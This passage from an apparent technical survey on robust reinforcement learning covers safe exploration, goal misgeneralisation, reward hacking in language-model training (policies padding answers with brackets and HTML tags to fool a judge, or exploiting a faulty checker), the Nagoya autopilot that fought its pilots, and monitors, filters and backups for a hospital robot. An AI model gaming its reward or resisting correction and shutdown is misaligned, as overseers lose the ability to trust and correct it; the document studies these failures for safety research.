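A designer can reduce ε with better or duplicate sensors, and L by training a smoother policy. However, a policy that responds too weakly to its sensors may react too late to a real obstacle. Keeping the robot farther from the limit reduces p. Liu and colleagues emphasise this distance, but in their formula, reducing p from 0.1 to zero lowers the bound only from 9.91 to 9.90. The distance helps more by giving the robot time to recover, which the formula does not include. C and γ are part of how the engineer measures cost, so changing them would lower the bound without making the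 robot safer.

### Sharpness-aware updates for safe exploration

A policy can also break limits during training, before anyone attacks it. Safe exploration means keeping these violations rare. *SHAPO* tries to do this by making each update to the weights more cautious. It applies SAM to the return minus the penalised cost, but stops the trial move towards a worse policy when the action probabilities have changed by a set amount δ, rather than when the weights have moved a set distance.

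*SHAPO* interprets the worse policy as a pessimistic estimate. A policy learned from limited data has uncertain weights, and the trial move finds the most plausible weights among those that put performance at or below a chosen low percentile. The most common setting in the experiments, δ = 0.0001, corresponds to the 5th percentile if training has provided about 13,500 independent samples. But successive steps of a robot are far from independent, so the true number of independent samples is unknown.

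In a calculation for a policy with a single Gaussian action and δ = 0.005, a bad action three standard deviations from the average has 30 per cent more influence on the update than in ordinary training, and an equally rare good action has 24 per cent less. With δ = 0.0001, the difference is only about 4 per cent in each direction. Within about one standard deviation of the average, the effect reverses, and bad actions have slightly less influence.

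The experiments added the method to four algorithms for constrained training, with five training runs each. In two tasks, a simple robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. In the other two, the Ant and Walker2d robots had to run without falling, and each fall counted as a violation. Across these tasks, the method reduced violations during training, raised the return, or did both. It also reduced violations in the worst episodes. On Ant, the 95th percentile of falls per episode dropped. On Walker2d, only the 80th percentile clearly dropped, and the 95th stayed near one.

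These gains could come from flatter regions of weight space or simply from added caution. Several results favour caution:

- Applying SAM only to the critic, the network that estimates future reward and cost, raised the return but did not make exploration safer, and could even increase the cost. Applying the new update only to the policy reduced violations markedly. Errors in the critic can be too high or too low, so making it robust to both doesn't favour safe actions.
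- In further tests with ordinary PPO, the method helped on Ant and Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode, but made little difference on HalfCheetah, which can't fail in this way. Lee and Yoon's version of SAM had raised HalfCheetah's return considerably, so if flatness were the main cause, HalfCheetah should have benefited here too. The two methods differ in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

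The caution has an effect beyond that of a heavier penalty on violations, which would normally reduce return in exchange for safety. The method improved the trade-off between the two at every initial penalty tested. Still, *SHAPO* didn't measure how flat the trained policies were, so flatness may have contributed. The experiments also didn't disturb the robot's sensors or physics when counting violations, so they don't show whether the trained policies would stay within a safety limit under attack.

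### The quantity that has to stay within its limit

A robust policy is safe only if its safety cost stays below the threshold under every change in the perturbation set. A policy with 20 violations per episode both with and without sensor noise is robust to the noise, but it breaks a limit of 5 in both cases. A policy can also keep its return steady while breaking a safety limit, as in Car-Run. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes Liu and colleagues' attacks but compares defences only by reward, so its results can't show whether a defended policy would respect a safety limit.

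The return is still needed to check that the robot is doing its job. When Liu and colleagues combined the smoothness penalty with their own attacks, two of the resulting Ant-Circle policies had no violations but earned returns of about 0.6, compared with 187 for the ordinary policy.

A policy with a low average cost can still fail badly in rare episodes. The coin-tossing robot described earlier stays within its average-cost limit of 5 even though it breaks the rule 101 times in one episode out of 25. If a single violation could injure someone, the limit should apply to every episode, or at least to a high percentile of episodes.

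## Robust pursuit of a wrong objective

A safety limit protects only against harms that engineers have listed. If a policy's objective is wrong in a way nobody listed, robustness can make the outcome worse. Suppose a hospital robot delivers medicine, and during training the patient was always in the last room of the corridor. The robot may have learned to go to the last room, whoever is in it. After the patient moves, a fragile robot that gets stuck in 40 per cent of runs takes the medicine to the wrong person in the other 60 per cent. A robust robot that gets stuck in only 5 per cent of runs takes it to the wrong person in 95 per cent. The fragile robot's mistake is also easier to discover, because someone has to free it when it gets stuck.

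A policy can acquire a wrong objective in two ways. In reward hacking, the reward is faulty, and the policy scores highly by doing something the designers did not want, as with the boat that went back and forth over one arrow tile. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the policy has learned to do something else that happened to earn the same reward in training. When the surroundings change, it still acts competently but scores poorly.

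### Skill without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of the second problem. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

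The success rate alone can hide this, because an agent may run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of the altered levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for a baseline agent. The study notes that this small lead could come from the standard agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in three other games.

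| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with two objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

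In Keys and Chests, only opening a chest earned reward, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, half the keys were useless. The maze with two objects is a weaker example of a wrong goal, because nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape mattered.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to identify what a policy has learned. PPO trains a critic, which estimates future reward, alongside the policy. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to positions at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. An engineer who inspected the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, but it had learned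 to move right.

To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a path through a grid: it heads for a particular square, with occasional random moves, or it results from fixed reactions to whatever is directly ahead. Paths to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7 per cent for paths that wandered at random after the starting point moved. Paths to the correct goal also scored 99.99 per cent, so the measure detects competence but not whether the goal is right. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the calculation becomes unmanageable in complex environments.

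### The kind of variation that corrects a goal

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other objective must match the intended one during training but not afterwards. Domain randomisation helps to produce robust skills, but it stops the two objectives from matching during training only if it varies the feature that the wrong objective relies on.

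The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied the obstacles but never the position of the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins placed anywhere. The maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear, and agents kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

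Training the hospital robot on wet floors and with heavy loads would therefore make it better at reaching the last room. Moving the patient during training would correct its goal, but only an engineer who suspected the problem would think to do that.

These experiments show that a policy can keep its skills in new conditions without keeping the intended goal. They did not compare more robust policies with less robust ones, so the claim that robustness makes the harm more dependable is still supported only by reasoning like the hospital example.

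### Why exploits might be sharp peaks

That reasoning assumes a policy can pursue a wrong objective as robustly as the right one. If exploits of a faulty reward worked only with finely tuned behaviour, training that favours tolerance would tend to avoid them. Johannes Ackermann and colleagues make this argument for language models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

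Their theory concerns a reward model, a network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, and the network learns scores whose difference predicts which answer they prefer. If the difference is x, the predicted probability is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The Bradley–Terry loss measures how poor these predictions are. The argument has three steps:

1. Penalising steep gradients leads training to flat maxima in weight space, as described earlier.
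2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar actions with very different scores.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually, two similar actions with very different scores mean that the reward model is wrong about that pair.

The second step assumes a policy that adds Gaussian noise Z of fixed width to an average action, and a score whose slope changes no faster than a rate β. Suppose the return falls by at most L̂ within the flat region, and the weight changes in that region can move the average action by a distance D. The slope of the score at the average action is then at most

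G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β·E‖Z‖

A pair of actions is sharp if the actions are at most δ apart and their scores differ by more than K. At least one action in a sharp pair must lie further than r = (K/δ − G)/β from the average, so the probability of a sharp pair is at most 2·P(‖Z‖ > r).

For example, take L̂ = 0.01, D = 0.1, β = 1 and a single action with noise of 0.1. Then G is about 0.23. If K/δ is 0.5, r is 0.27, or 2.7 standard deviations, and at most 1.4 per cent of pairs are sharp. If the same weight changes moved the action by only 0.01, G would be about 1.09 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The guarantee requires a lower limit on D, but the paper's formula gives an upper limit. Lee and Yoon's theorem has the same gap.

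The third step assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between actions. When K is larger than Lδ, the loss exceeds its lowest possible value by at least

2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P(sharp pair)

If the true rewards of two similar actions differ by at most 0.1 but their scores differ by more than 2, this comes to about 0.25 times the probability of such a pair.

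A robot's true reward may not be Lipschitz, since a slightly different steering angle can turn a near miss into a collision. Very different scores for two similar actions would then be correct. Avoiding such actions might still be wise, because it would keep the robot further from a collision, but the theorem would not justify it.

The third step also works in only one direction. Sharp pairs imply an inaccurate reward model, but a reward model can be inaccurate without them. Suppose it wrongly adds 5 points to every answer in a broad region, and this draws the policy there. Comparisons between the policy's own answers would show no error because the 5 points cancel out. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour maxima that are flat but wrong. The method could then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient would be misleading. They did not see this in their experiments.

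### Results on language and image models

Language models choose from a discrete set of words, and there is no obvious distance between two answers, so the theory does not strictly apply to them. The evidence that the method works on them is experimental. In one set of experiments, Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model on school mathematics problems. One reward came from fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. The other came from a second language model, which knew the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The usual defence against hacking is a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the original model. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

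| Reward | Model size (weights) | Before training | No protection | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge model | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge model | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The judge was much easier to exploit than the rules. Without protection, the policy learned to add many brackets and new HTML tags, which raised the score the judge gave while accuracy fell. The larger model ended up far worse than before training. Gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy in every row, but each result for the larger model comes from a single run.

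The method also helped when the reward came from a preference model. A policy with 3 billion weights won 59 per cent of comparisons with reference answers when trained with the method, 53 per cent with a KL penalty, and 44 per cent with neither. For a policy with 0.5 billion weights, the method's advantage over the KL penalty was less than two percentage points.

A further experiment measured sharpness directly by altering a model's weights at random 32 times at each checkpoint and recording the largest drop in score. Within each phase of training, the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's error fell together. This supports the proposed link, but all three could also have fallen because training was settling down.

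Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, found a similar pattern in image generation. They trained a model to raise its score from one automatic image scorer and used two other scorers as stand-ins for human preference. They measured sharpness by how far the first scorer's rating fell after a small, harmful change to the image. As sharpness rose during training, the other two scores fell, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. Training on the lowest score among slightly altered versions of each image reduced reward hacking, as did a version of SAM that altered the weights, and the two worked best together. These correlations are also between quantities that change during training, so they do not prove that sharpness causes reward hacking.

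### Random errors and systematic errors

Whether flatness helps depends on the kind of error in the reward. Suppose a scorer rates 1,000 equally good actions with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If each rating has an independent error, averaging 100 ratings per action reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.1. The highest-rated action then seems only about 0.3 better than it is, and more ratings shrink this gap. If each action has a fixed error, the highest-rated action seems about 3.2 better than it is, however often the scorer rates it.

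The fixed errors in this example average zero over all actions, but training does not sample all actions equally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over its training data and still mislead a policy, because optimisation concentrates where the error is large and positive.

Flatness can help with fixed errors that change quickly from one action to the next. If a policy's score is an average over 100 neighbouring actions with independent errors, averaging cuts the standard deviation of the error to a tenth. If all 100 actions share the same error, averaging does not reduce it. A method that searches for flat maxima therefore filters out errors narrower than the neighbourhood it tests and leaves wider ones in place. Evidence that flat policies tolerate uncertain rewards, such as Lee and Yoon's, does not show that they resist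 a systematically wrong reward.

Some exploits are clearly not narrow. Whether a behaviour counts as hacking depends on the designers' intentions, which the reward function does not contain, so there is no general reason for an exploit to need finer tuning than the intended behaviour. The boat only had to repeat two moves, and a mistake would probably have reduced its reward only slightly, whereas driving a full lap requires a longer sequence of correct moves.

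*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained language models using GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, with a checker that consistently accepted certain wrong answers. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. This happened in all five runs, with only 320 sampled answers per run. More than half of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, so training did not have to find a rare exploit. The figures do not measure how sharp the final maximum was, but behaviour this common is unlikely to depend on precise parameter values.

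An exploit can also spread because one set of weights answers every question. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), the rate of hacked answers ranged from 5 to 100 per cent when one policy was shared across questions, but stayed below the original model's rate when a separate policy was trained for each question. Sharing could either amplify or suppress hacking. In one case where it suppressed hacking, a strong KL penalty removed the benefit and lowered accuracy from 98 to 82 per cent, because the penalty kept the policy close to the original model's mix of right and wrong answers.

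*Flat-RLVR*, which applies SAM to language models, illustrates the same limit. It shows theoretically that, under certain conditions, flatness stops training from concentrating on a few correct answers at the expense of rarer ones. But an answer counts as correct whenever the checker accepts it, so with a faulty checker the method could preserve rare exploits just as it preserves rare good answers.

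### The dispute over evolution strategies

Evolution strategies average the return over altered copies of a network, so they should also filter out narrow exploits. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) reported evidence of this in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, where they applied the method to language models with billions of weights, using only 30 altered copies per update.

In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Asked to name a primary colour, for example, the model could score as well with three nonsense characters as with "Red". When trained using GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Stronger penalties prevented this. Training with an evolution strategy and no KL penalty earned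 a similar reward but never produced such strings in four runs at each of two settings.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that networks with weights similar to a hacked network's usually score badly on average. The second is that GRPO picks each word partly at random, which gives it many chances to find a symbol that exploits the reward, while the evolution strategy's altered copies always choose the most likely word. Only the first explanation involves flatness, and the experiment does not separate the two. Qiu and colleagues say that direct evidence for the effect of smoothing is still missing.

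An evolution strategy estimates a gradient, and with very small noise it climbs the same function as a policy-gradient method, so there would be little reason to expect the two to behave differently. The noise here was small, with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 0.0015 per weight, but the penalty for curvature adds up over all the weights. With noise of 0.001 and 7 billion weights, an average curvature of only −0.00003 per weight would lower the reward by 0.1, so the two methods could still behave differently.

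An evolution strategy can also move towards a narrow exploit if it happens to sample one. Qiu and colleagues standardised the rewards in each update but did not replace them with ranks, so if one of 30 copies found an exploit and the other 29 scored equally, that copy would have 29 times as much influence on the update as any other. Whether training then moved all the way to the exploit would depend on how often later copies landed on it, which depends on how wide it is.

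A third possibility is that the evolution strategy avoided nonsense by changing the model less. Its average KL divergence from the original model, which measures how much the answers changed, was 0.27 and 0.81 at the two settings, compared with 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO. But in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), models trained with evolution strategies drifted several orders of magnitude further than those trained with GRPO and lost more of their earlier skills. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that the suggested cause is larger updates that affect more of the weights.

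These 2026 comparisons measured drift and forgetting, not reward hacking, so the claim that evolution strategies lead to less reward hacking rests mainly on one model and one reward. A more direct test would compare policies that hack the reward with policies that earn the same reward without hacking, and measure how quickly each policy's reward falls as its weights are altered.

### An autopilot that opposed its pilots

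People need a way to stop or redirect a controller that has the wrong objective. If they push the machine, the controller may not distinguish the push from any other disturbance. The G1 humanoid in *CAP* trained with random shoves so that it would recover its commanded motion. A bystander who shoved it away from a child would apply the same kind of force.

An aircraft accident shows what can happen when a controller cancels a human correction. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya in Japan at night. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese inquiry, and the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, an account by the US aviation regulator, describe the following sequence:

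1. At about 1,000 feet, the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered a lever that selected go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path.
2. The crew engaged the autopilot, which also went into go-around mode. The first officer kept pushing the control column forward to descend.
3. The column moved the elevators, the smaller control surfaces on the tail, to lower the nose. To keep the aircraft climbing, the autopilot moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface about three times as large, to its nose-up limit. The two worked against each other for about 30 seconds.
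4. The autopilot was off by about 700 feet, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. An automatic protection against stalling then increased thrust, which raised the nose further.
5. The captain took over and soon decided to climb away. The aircraft rose steeply to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found no malfunction that contributed to the accident. The autopilot did what its mode required and treated the first officer's push as an error to correct. Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident* describes the case as a conflict of goals between the automatic system and the crew.

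The manufacturer had designed the controls so that pilots could overpower a faulty autopilot. In most modes, pushing the column with more than 15 kilograms of force disconnected the autopilot, but in landing and go-around modes it did not. In those modes, overpowering the autopilot moved the elevators but did not stop the stabiliser. Similar conflicts had occurred in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 case, the aircraft pitched up to 88 degrees and went through four steep climbs before the crew recovered. In June 1993, Airbus offered a modification that would let such a push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as recommended, and the airline postponed it until the flight computers needed repair. According to the FAA, the change became mandatory after the accident.

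The crew also had no clear warning. The original design sounded an alarm when the stabiliser moved. After a British regulator asked Airbus to reduce how often it sounded during automatic landings, Airbus removed it completely for flight with the autopilot in command. The autopilot's design was only part of the explanation. The Commission also listed the crew's poor understanding of the system, unclear manuals and the captain's delay in taking over as causes.

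### How far the comparison holds for learned policies

Engineers wrote the A300's autopilot by hand, and the manual warned pilots not to work against it. Once the engineers understood the problem, they could add a rule that disconnects the autopilot when a pilot pushes hard on the controls. A trained network has no single rule to edit, so its designers would have to build the disconnection outside the network or include human corrections in training.

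Training can still produce a tendency to cancel a steady push. If someone pulled down on the drone trained with randomised gravity, it would presumably increase its thrust, because the pull would resemble stronger gravity.

The autopilot's opposition also built up over time and remained after the autopilot disconnected. A policy that responds only to current sensor readings can't build up opposition this way because it has no memory, although its motors may still be pushing hard when the person lets go. A policy with memory could behave more like the A300's stabiliser.

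A policy trained to reject disturbances can still be corrected by a separate route. For example, a humanoid that resists shoves can still stop on command, provided its training included such commands. Training a policy to tolerate false observations need not prevent this either, if the change in the stop signal is much larger than the errors the policy learned to ignore. If the allowed error is 0.05, a signal that changes from 0 to 1 remains distinct.

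Langosco and colleagues raise the more serious concern that a highly advanced system with a wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down. The Nagoya accident is not an example of this, because the pilots could disconnect the autopilot with a button at any time. The danger arose because the autopilot did not treat the pilots' correction as an instruction.

Engineers can also correct a policy by retraining it, but tolerance of weight changes could make this harder. Sabbaghi and colleagues prepared language models to keep their safety behaviour through later training, and a similar method might preserve harmful behaviour just as well. A very flat region can also leave retraining without a clear direction, as it did for Nisioti and colleagues' evolution strategy on the tasks with reversed actions. A policy with a wrong objective in such a region might therefore be hard to correct.

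## Testing and running a learned controller in the field

Evidence of robustness helps an engineer only if it covers changes the robot will encounter. Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines between wards. A learned policy takes input from a laser scanner, a camera and the wheel speeds, and controls the wheel motors. The robot must not touch anyone or travel faster than 1.2 metres per second.

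### From hazards to perturbation sets

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and an accident as the harm that occurs when controls on the hazard are too weak. For example, a heavy robot moving among patients is a hazard, and it causes an accident if it runs over someone's foot.

For each hazard, the engineer asks what change could lead to an accident and how large that change could be. Staff can weigh the loaded robot, measure how quickly it brakes on a freshly mopped floor, and log how long commands take to reach the motors. The engineer uses these measurements to define the perturbation sets. The ranges below are invented for the example.

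| Hazard | Changes to test | Main measure | Evidence that bears on it | What weight robustness adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding or memory faults alter the weights | 8-bit rounding; flipped bits at the chip's error rate | Safety cost | Runs with damaged weights on the robot's own chip | Direct evidence, if the damage is of the same kind |
| A worn motor delivers less force | 70 to 100 per cent of normal force | Safety cost on ramps | Action robustness | Some evidence |
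| Heavy load or wet floor | 0 to 40 kg; dry to freshly mopped | Stopping distance | Environment robustness | Weak evidence, from simulation |
| Dirty scanner or forged readings | Missing beams; random and worst-case errors | Safety cost | Observation and adversarial robustness | Weak evidence |
| Commands reach the motors late | Delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, constant and temporary | Stopping distance | Delay margin | None |
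| Someone steps into the robot's path | Different distances and walking speeds | Contacts | Tests with changes during a run | None |
| The reward favours speeding | Routes where speeding saves time | Time spent speeding | Safety cost, with and without disturbances | None |
| A patient has changed rooms | Patients in unusual rooms | Deliveries to the right person | Tests of the learned goal | None |
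| Staff hold the robot back or lift it | A steady push; wheels off the floor | Response to the stop button | Tests of human intervention | None |
| An intruder sends commands | Commands from unknown devices | Commands accepted | Security tests | None |

Six of the ten rows are marked "none". No small change to the weights resembles a person stepping out of a doorway or a patient moving to another ward. A policy that keeps its return under altered weights may still speed or deliver to the wrong room as often as before. Late commands are a less obvious case. They make the robot do what suited an earlier moment, and a fixed change to the weights can't reproduce that error.

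### Choosing what to measure

The return shows whether the robot still does its job, but it can hold steady while the robot breaks a safety limit, so each limit needs its own measure. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list several forms that a limit can take:

- The average total cost of an episode must stay below a threshold.
- The probability that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold must stay below a stated value.
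- The cost must stay below a threshold at every single step.

For contact with people, the hospital needs the last of these. For speeding, it might accept a limit on probability, such as speeding for more than two seconds in at most one delivery in 1,000. A limit on the average would be too weak, because the average can stay low even if a few deliveries are very bad.

Testers also need to measure recovery. If the camera freezes for two seconds, they can record how far the robot strays from its path and how long it takes to get back. Two policies with the same return may differ greatly on these measures, because a few bad seconds have little effect on the return over a long delivery.

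### Changes alone, together and during a run

The engineer first varies one quantity at a time, from its normal value to the end of its range and beyond, to find where the robot fails. Braking shows why this is not enough. A robot travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, stops after

v·t + v²/(2a)

Suppose a nurse steps out of a doorway 1.3 metres ahead of the robot, which is travelling at 1.2 metres per second.

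| Floor | Deceleration (m/s²) | Delay (s) | Stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Wet | 0.75 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| Dry | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| Wet | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.68 |

The robot stops in time on a wet floor or with a long delay, but hits the nurse when the two occur together, because each uses up part of the same 1.3 metres. The simulated arms in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also failed under some pairs of changes that they had mostly handled one at a time.

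Ten kinds of change make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so the engineer has to choose which combinations to test first. These should be combinations of changes that reduce the same margin. Here, heavy loads, wet floors, delay and weak brakes all lengthen the stopping distance.

Some changes should also begin partway through a run. A policy with memory may have adapted to a dry floor by the time it reaches a wet patch, and a delay that starts during braking is more dangerous than one that starts while the robot is parked. Randomly timed changes would rarely fall at such moments, so the tester should time some changes deliberately.

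### What 3,000 clean trials show

Suppose the robot then completes 3,000 independent trials without touching anyone. If the probability of a contact in one trial is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence is the value at which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were that high, only one in twenty series of 3,000 trials would have no contacts. A single contact in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

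A limit of 0.1 per cent is still high for a busy hospital. Twenty robots each making 50 deliveries a day would make 1,000 in total, so this result is compatible with one contact every day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean trials, or more than eight years for this fleet. Simulation can supply that many, but the limit would then apply to the simulator, and someone would still have to show separately that the simulator resembles the hospital.

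The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose they consist of 100 runs in each of 30 corridors, and the outcome depends entirely on the corridor. The tester then has 30 independent results, not 3,000, and the limit is 9.5 per cent.

The limit covers only the conditions the tester sampled. If all 3,000 trials took place on dry floors but 2 per cent of real deliveries cross a wet one, the trials don't rule out a contact on every wet delivery. The overall limit is then about 2.1 per cent, and more dry trials would hardly lower it. The tester needs a separate series on wet floors, and a new series after each retraining, because retraining produces a new policy.

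### Searching for failures

If a dangerous combination arises in 0.05 per cent of trials, there is about a 22 per cent chance that 3,000 random trials will never produce it. A search that uses the result of each trial to choose the next can find such combinations in fewer trials.

Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, developed a search for the smallest change in a machine's dynamics that leads to a broken safety rule. One of their examples is a simulated car that has to stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit, the same kind of task in which false sensor readings had made a car speed. The search goes as follows:

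1. Write the rule as a formula. For the car, the sideways position must stay below C₁ and the speed below C₂ at all times, in either direction.
2. Score each run by its smallest margin. At every moment, take the smaller of C₁ − |y| and C₂ − |v|, where y is the sideways position and v the speed, and keep the lowest value of the run. A negative score means that the car broke the rule.
3. For a given change in the dynamics, search for the run with the lowest score.
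4. Use these scores to choose new changes, favouring small ones that break the rule.

Steps 3 and 4 both used CMA-ES, a relative of the evolution strategies described earlier that adjusts the distribution it samples from as it runs. Each search tried 100 changes, with 100 runs per change. These searches found violations in all six tasks. A more standard search, which handled the change and the run together, found no violations in one task and could not represent another. In the remaining four, the smallest violation it found was further from normal conditions than the one found using steps 3 and 4.

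For the car, the smallest change from the normal settings that led to a violation was a distance of 0.156, on a scale adjusted for the range of each setting. Weakening the car's steering response by 17 per cent and its speed response by 18 per cent gives a distance of 0.19. A simulator could plausibly differ from a real vehicle by that much.

On the hospital robot, such a search might find a collision on a slightly damp floor, with a deceleration of 1.0 metre per second squared and a delay of 0.49 seconds. Both changes are milder than those the robot handled in separate tests.

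A search can't establish how often a failure will happen, because it selects for harmful trials. It also can't prove that every change smaller than the one it found is safe. Zhang and colleagues consider an exhaustive calculation intractable for neural controllers, so 0.156 is only an upper limit on the car's true margin. The engineer therefore needs a search to find failures to correct, and then new random trials to estimate the rate of those that remain.

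### Runtime monitors

Testing will miss some failures, so engineers add protections that work even if the policy is fragile. The simplest is a monitor, a program that tracks the robot's signals and raises an alarm when they leave their normal range. Bragg and Habli recommend watching for warning signs that a system is approaching an unsafe state, because accident records can't help prevent the first accident.

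A monitor works only if the fault changes one of its signals early enough for a person or another system to respond. An alarm three seconds after a fault is soon enough for a slow leak of brake fluid, but too late to prevent a collision with a nurse in a doorway. The alarm threshold is also a compromise, because a monitor misses faults if it is too loose and produces so many false alarms if it is too tight that staff start to ignore them.

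### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and replaces any command that would be unsafe. For the hospital robot, it could limit the speed according to the clear distance d ahead:

v = −a·t + √(a²t² + 2a·d)

This is the highest speed from which the robot can stop within d. With a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.2 seconds and 0.72 metres of clear floor, the filter allows up to 1.2 metres per second. The limit applies whether the policy commands a higher speed because of a faulty reward, a flipped bit or an attack.

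The filter depends on its model of braking. On a wet floor, where the deceleration is 0.75 metres per second squared, a robot that the filter allowed to travel at 1.2 metres per second would still be moving at 0.85 metres per second when it reached the obstacle. If the engineer assumed a wet floor everywhere, the filter would allow only 0.9 metres per second at that distance, and every dry delivery would take longer, although the robot would lose time only near obstacles.

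The filter also needs a measurement of the clear distance. If it relies on the same laser scanner as the policy, both will miss a glass door that the scanner can't detect. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake in one delivery out of 1,000 and the filter fails to catch one mistake in 100. If the two failures were independent, a dangerous mistake would get past the filter in one delivery out of 100,000. But if a tenth of the policy's mistakes come from scanner faults that also make the filter fail, the rate is about eleven times as high. A separate bumper or a second kind of sensor would therefore help more than a better filter that uses the same scanner.

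A filter can only choose among the commands available. If a child runs into the robot's path from half a metre away, there may be no command that prevents contact. A filter can also create situations that were not in the policy's training, for example by holding the robot still while the policy keeps commanding it to move forward. Engineers should therefore test the policy with the filter on. They should also test it with the filter off, because good results with the filter on may hide constant mistakes by the policy.

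### Backup controllers

A backup controller takes over completely when a monitor detects that the learned policy can't be trusted. It is usually a short program that engineers can check by hand, such as one that brakes in a straight line. This lets the robot use a complicated policy most of the time while relying on a simple one for safety.

The monitor has to hand over control while the backup can still succeed. On a wet floor, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop from full speed, so a handover at 0.9 metres is too late, however good the backup is.

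Bragg and Habli propose an outline for a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In their outline, engineers have to show that the learned system is safe in its normal configuration and when it changes its behaviour, that its fail-safe state is safe, and that it can reach that state safely.

A backup controller that simply stops the robot is safe in most corridors, but the stopped robot may block a fire door, or roll back down a ramp if its parking brake is weak. Cutting the power makes a humanoid fall over and a drone drop, so their backups have to balance or land the machine, which makes them more complicated and harder to verify. Backups also run so rarely that a fault in one can go unnoticed for years, so they need regular tests of their own.

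### Faults that a good policy hides

Robustness can make a growing fault harder to notice. Suppose the hospital's steepest ramp needs 80 per cent of a new motor's force, and the motor loses half a per cent of its original force each week. When the wheels turn too slowly, the policy commands more force. On the ramp, it commands 89 per cent of the maximum after 20 weeks and 100 per cent after 40. Deliveries arrive on time and the return stays the same until then, but in the following weeks the robot can no longer climb the ramp.

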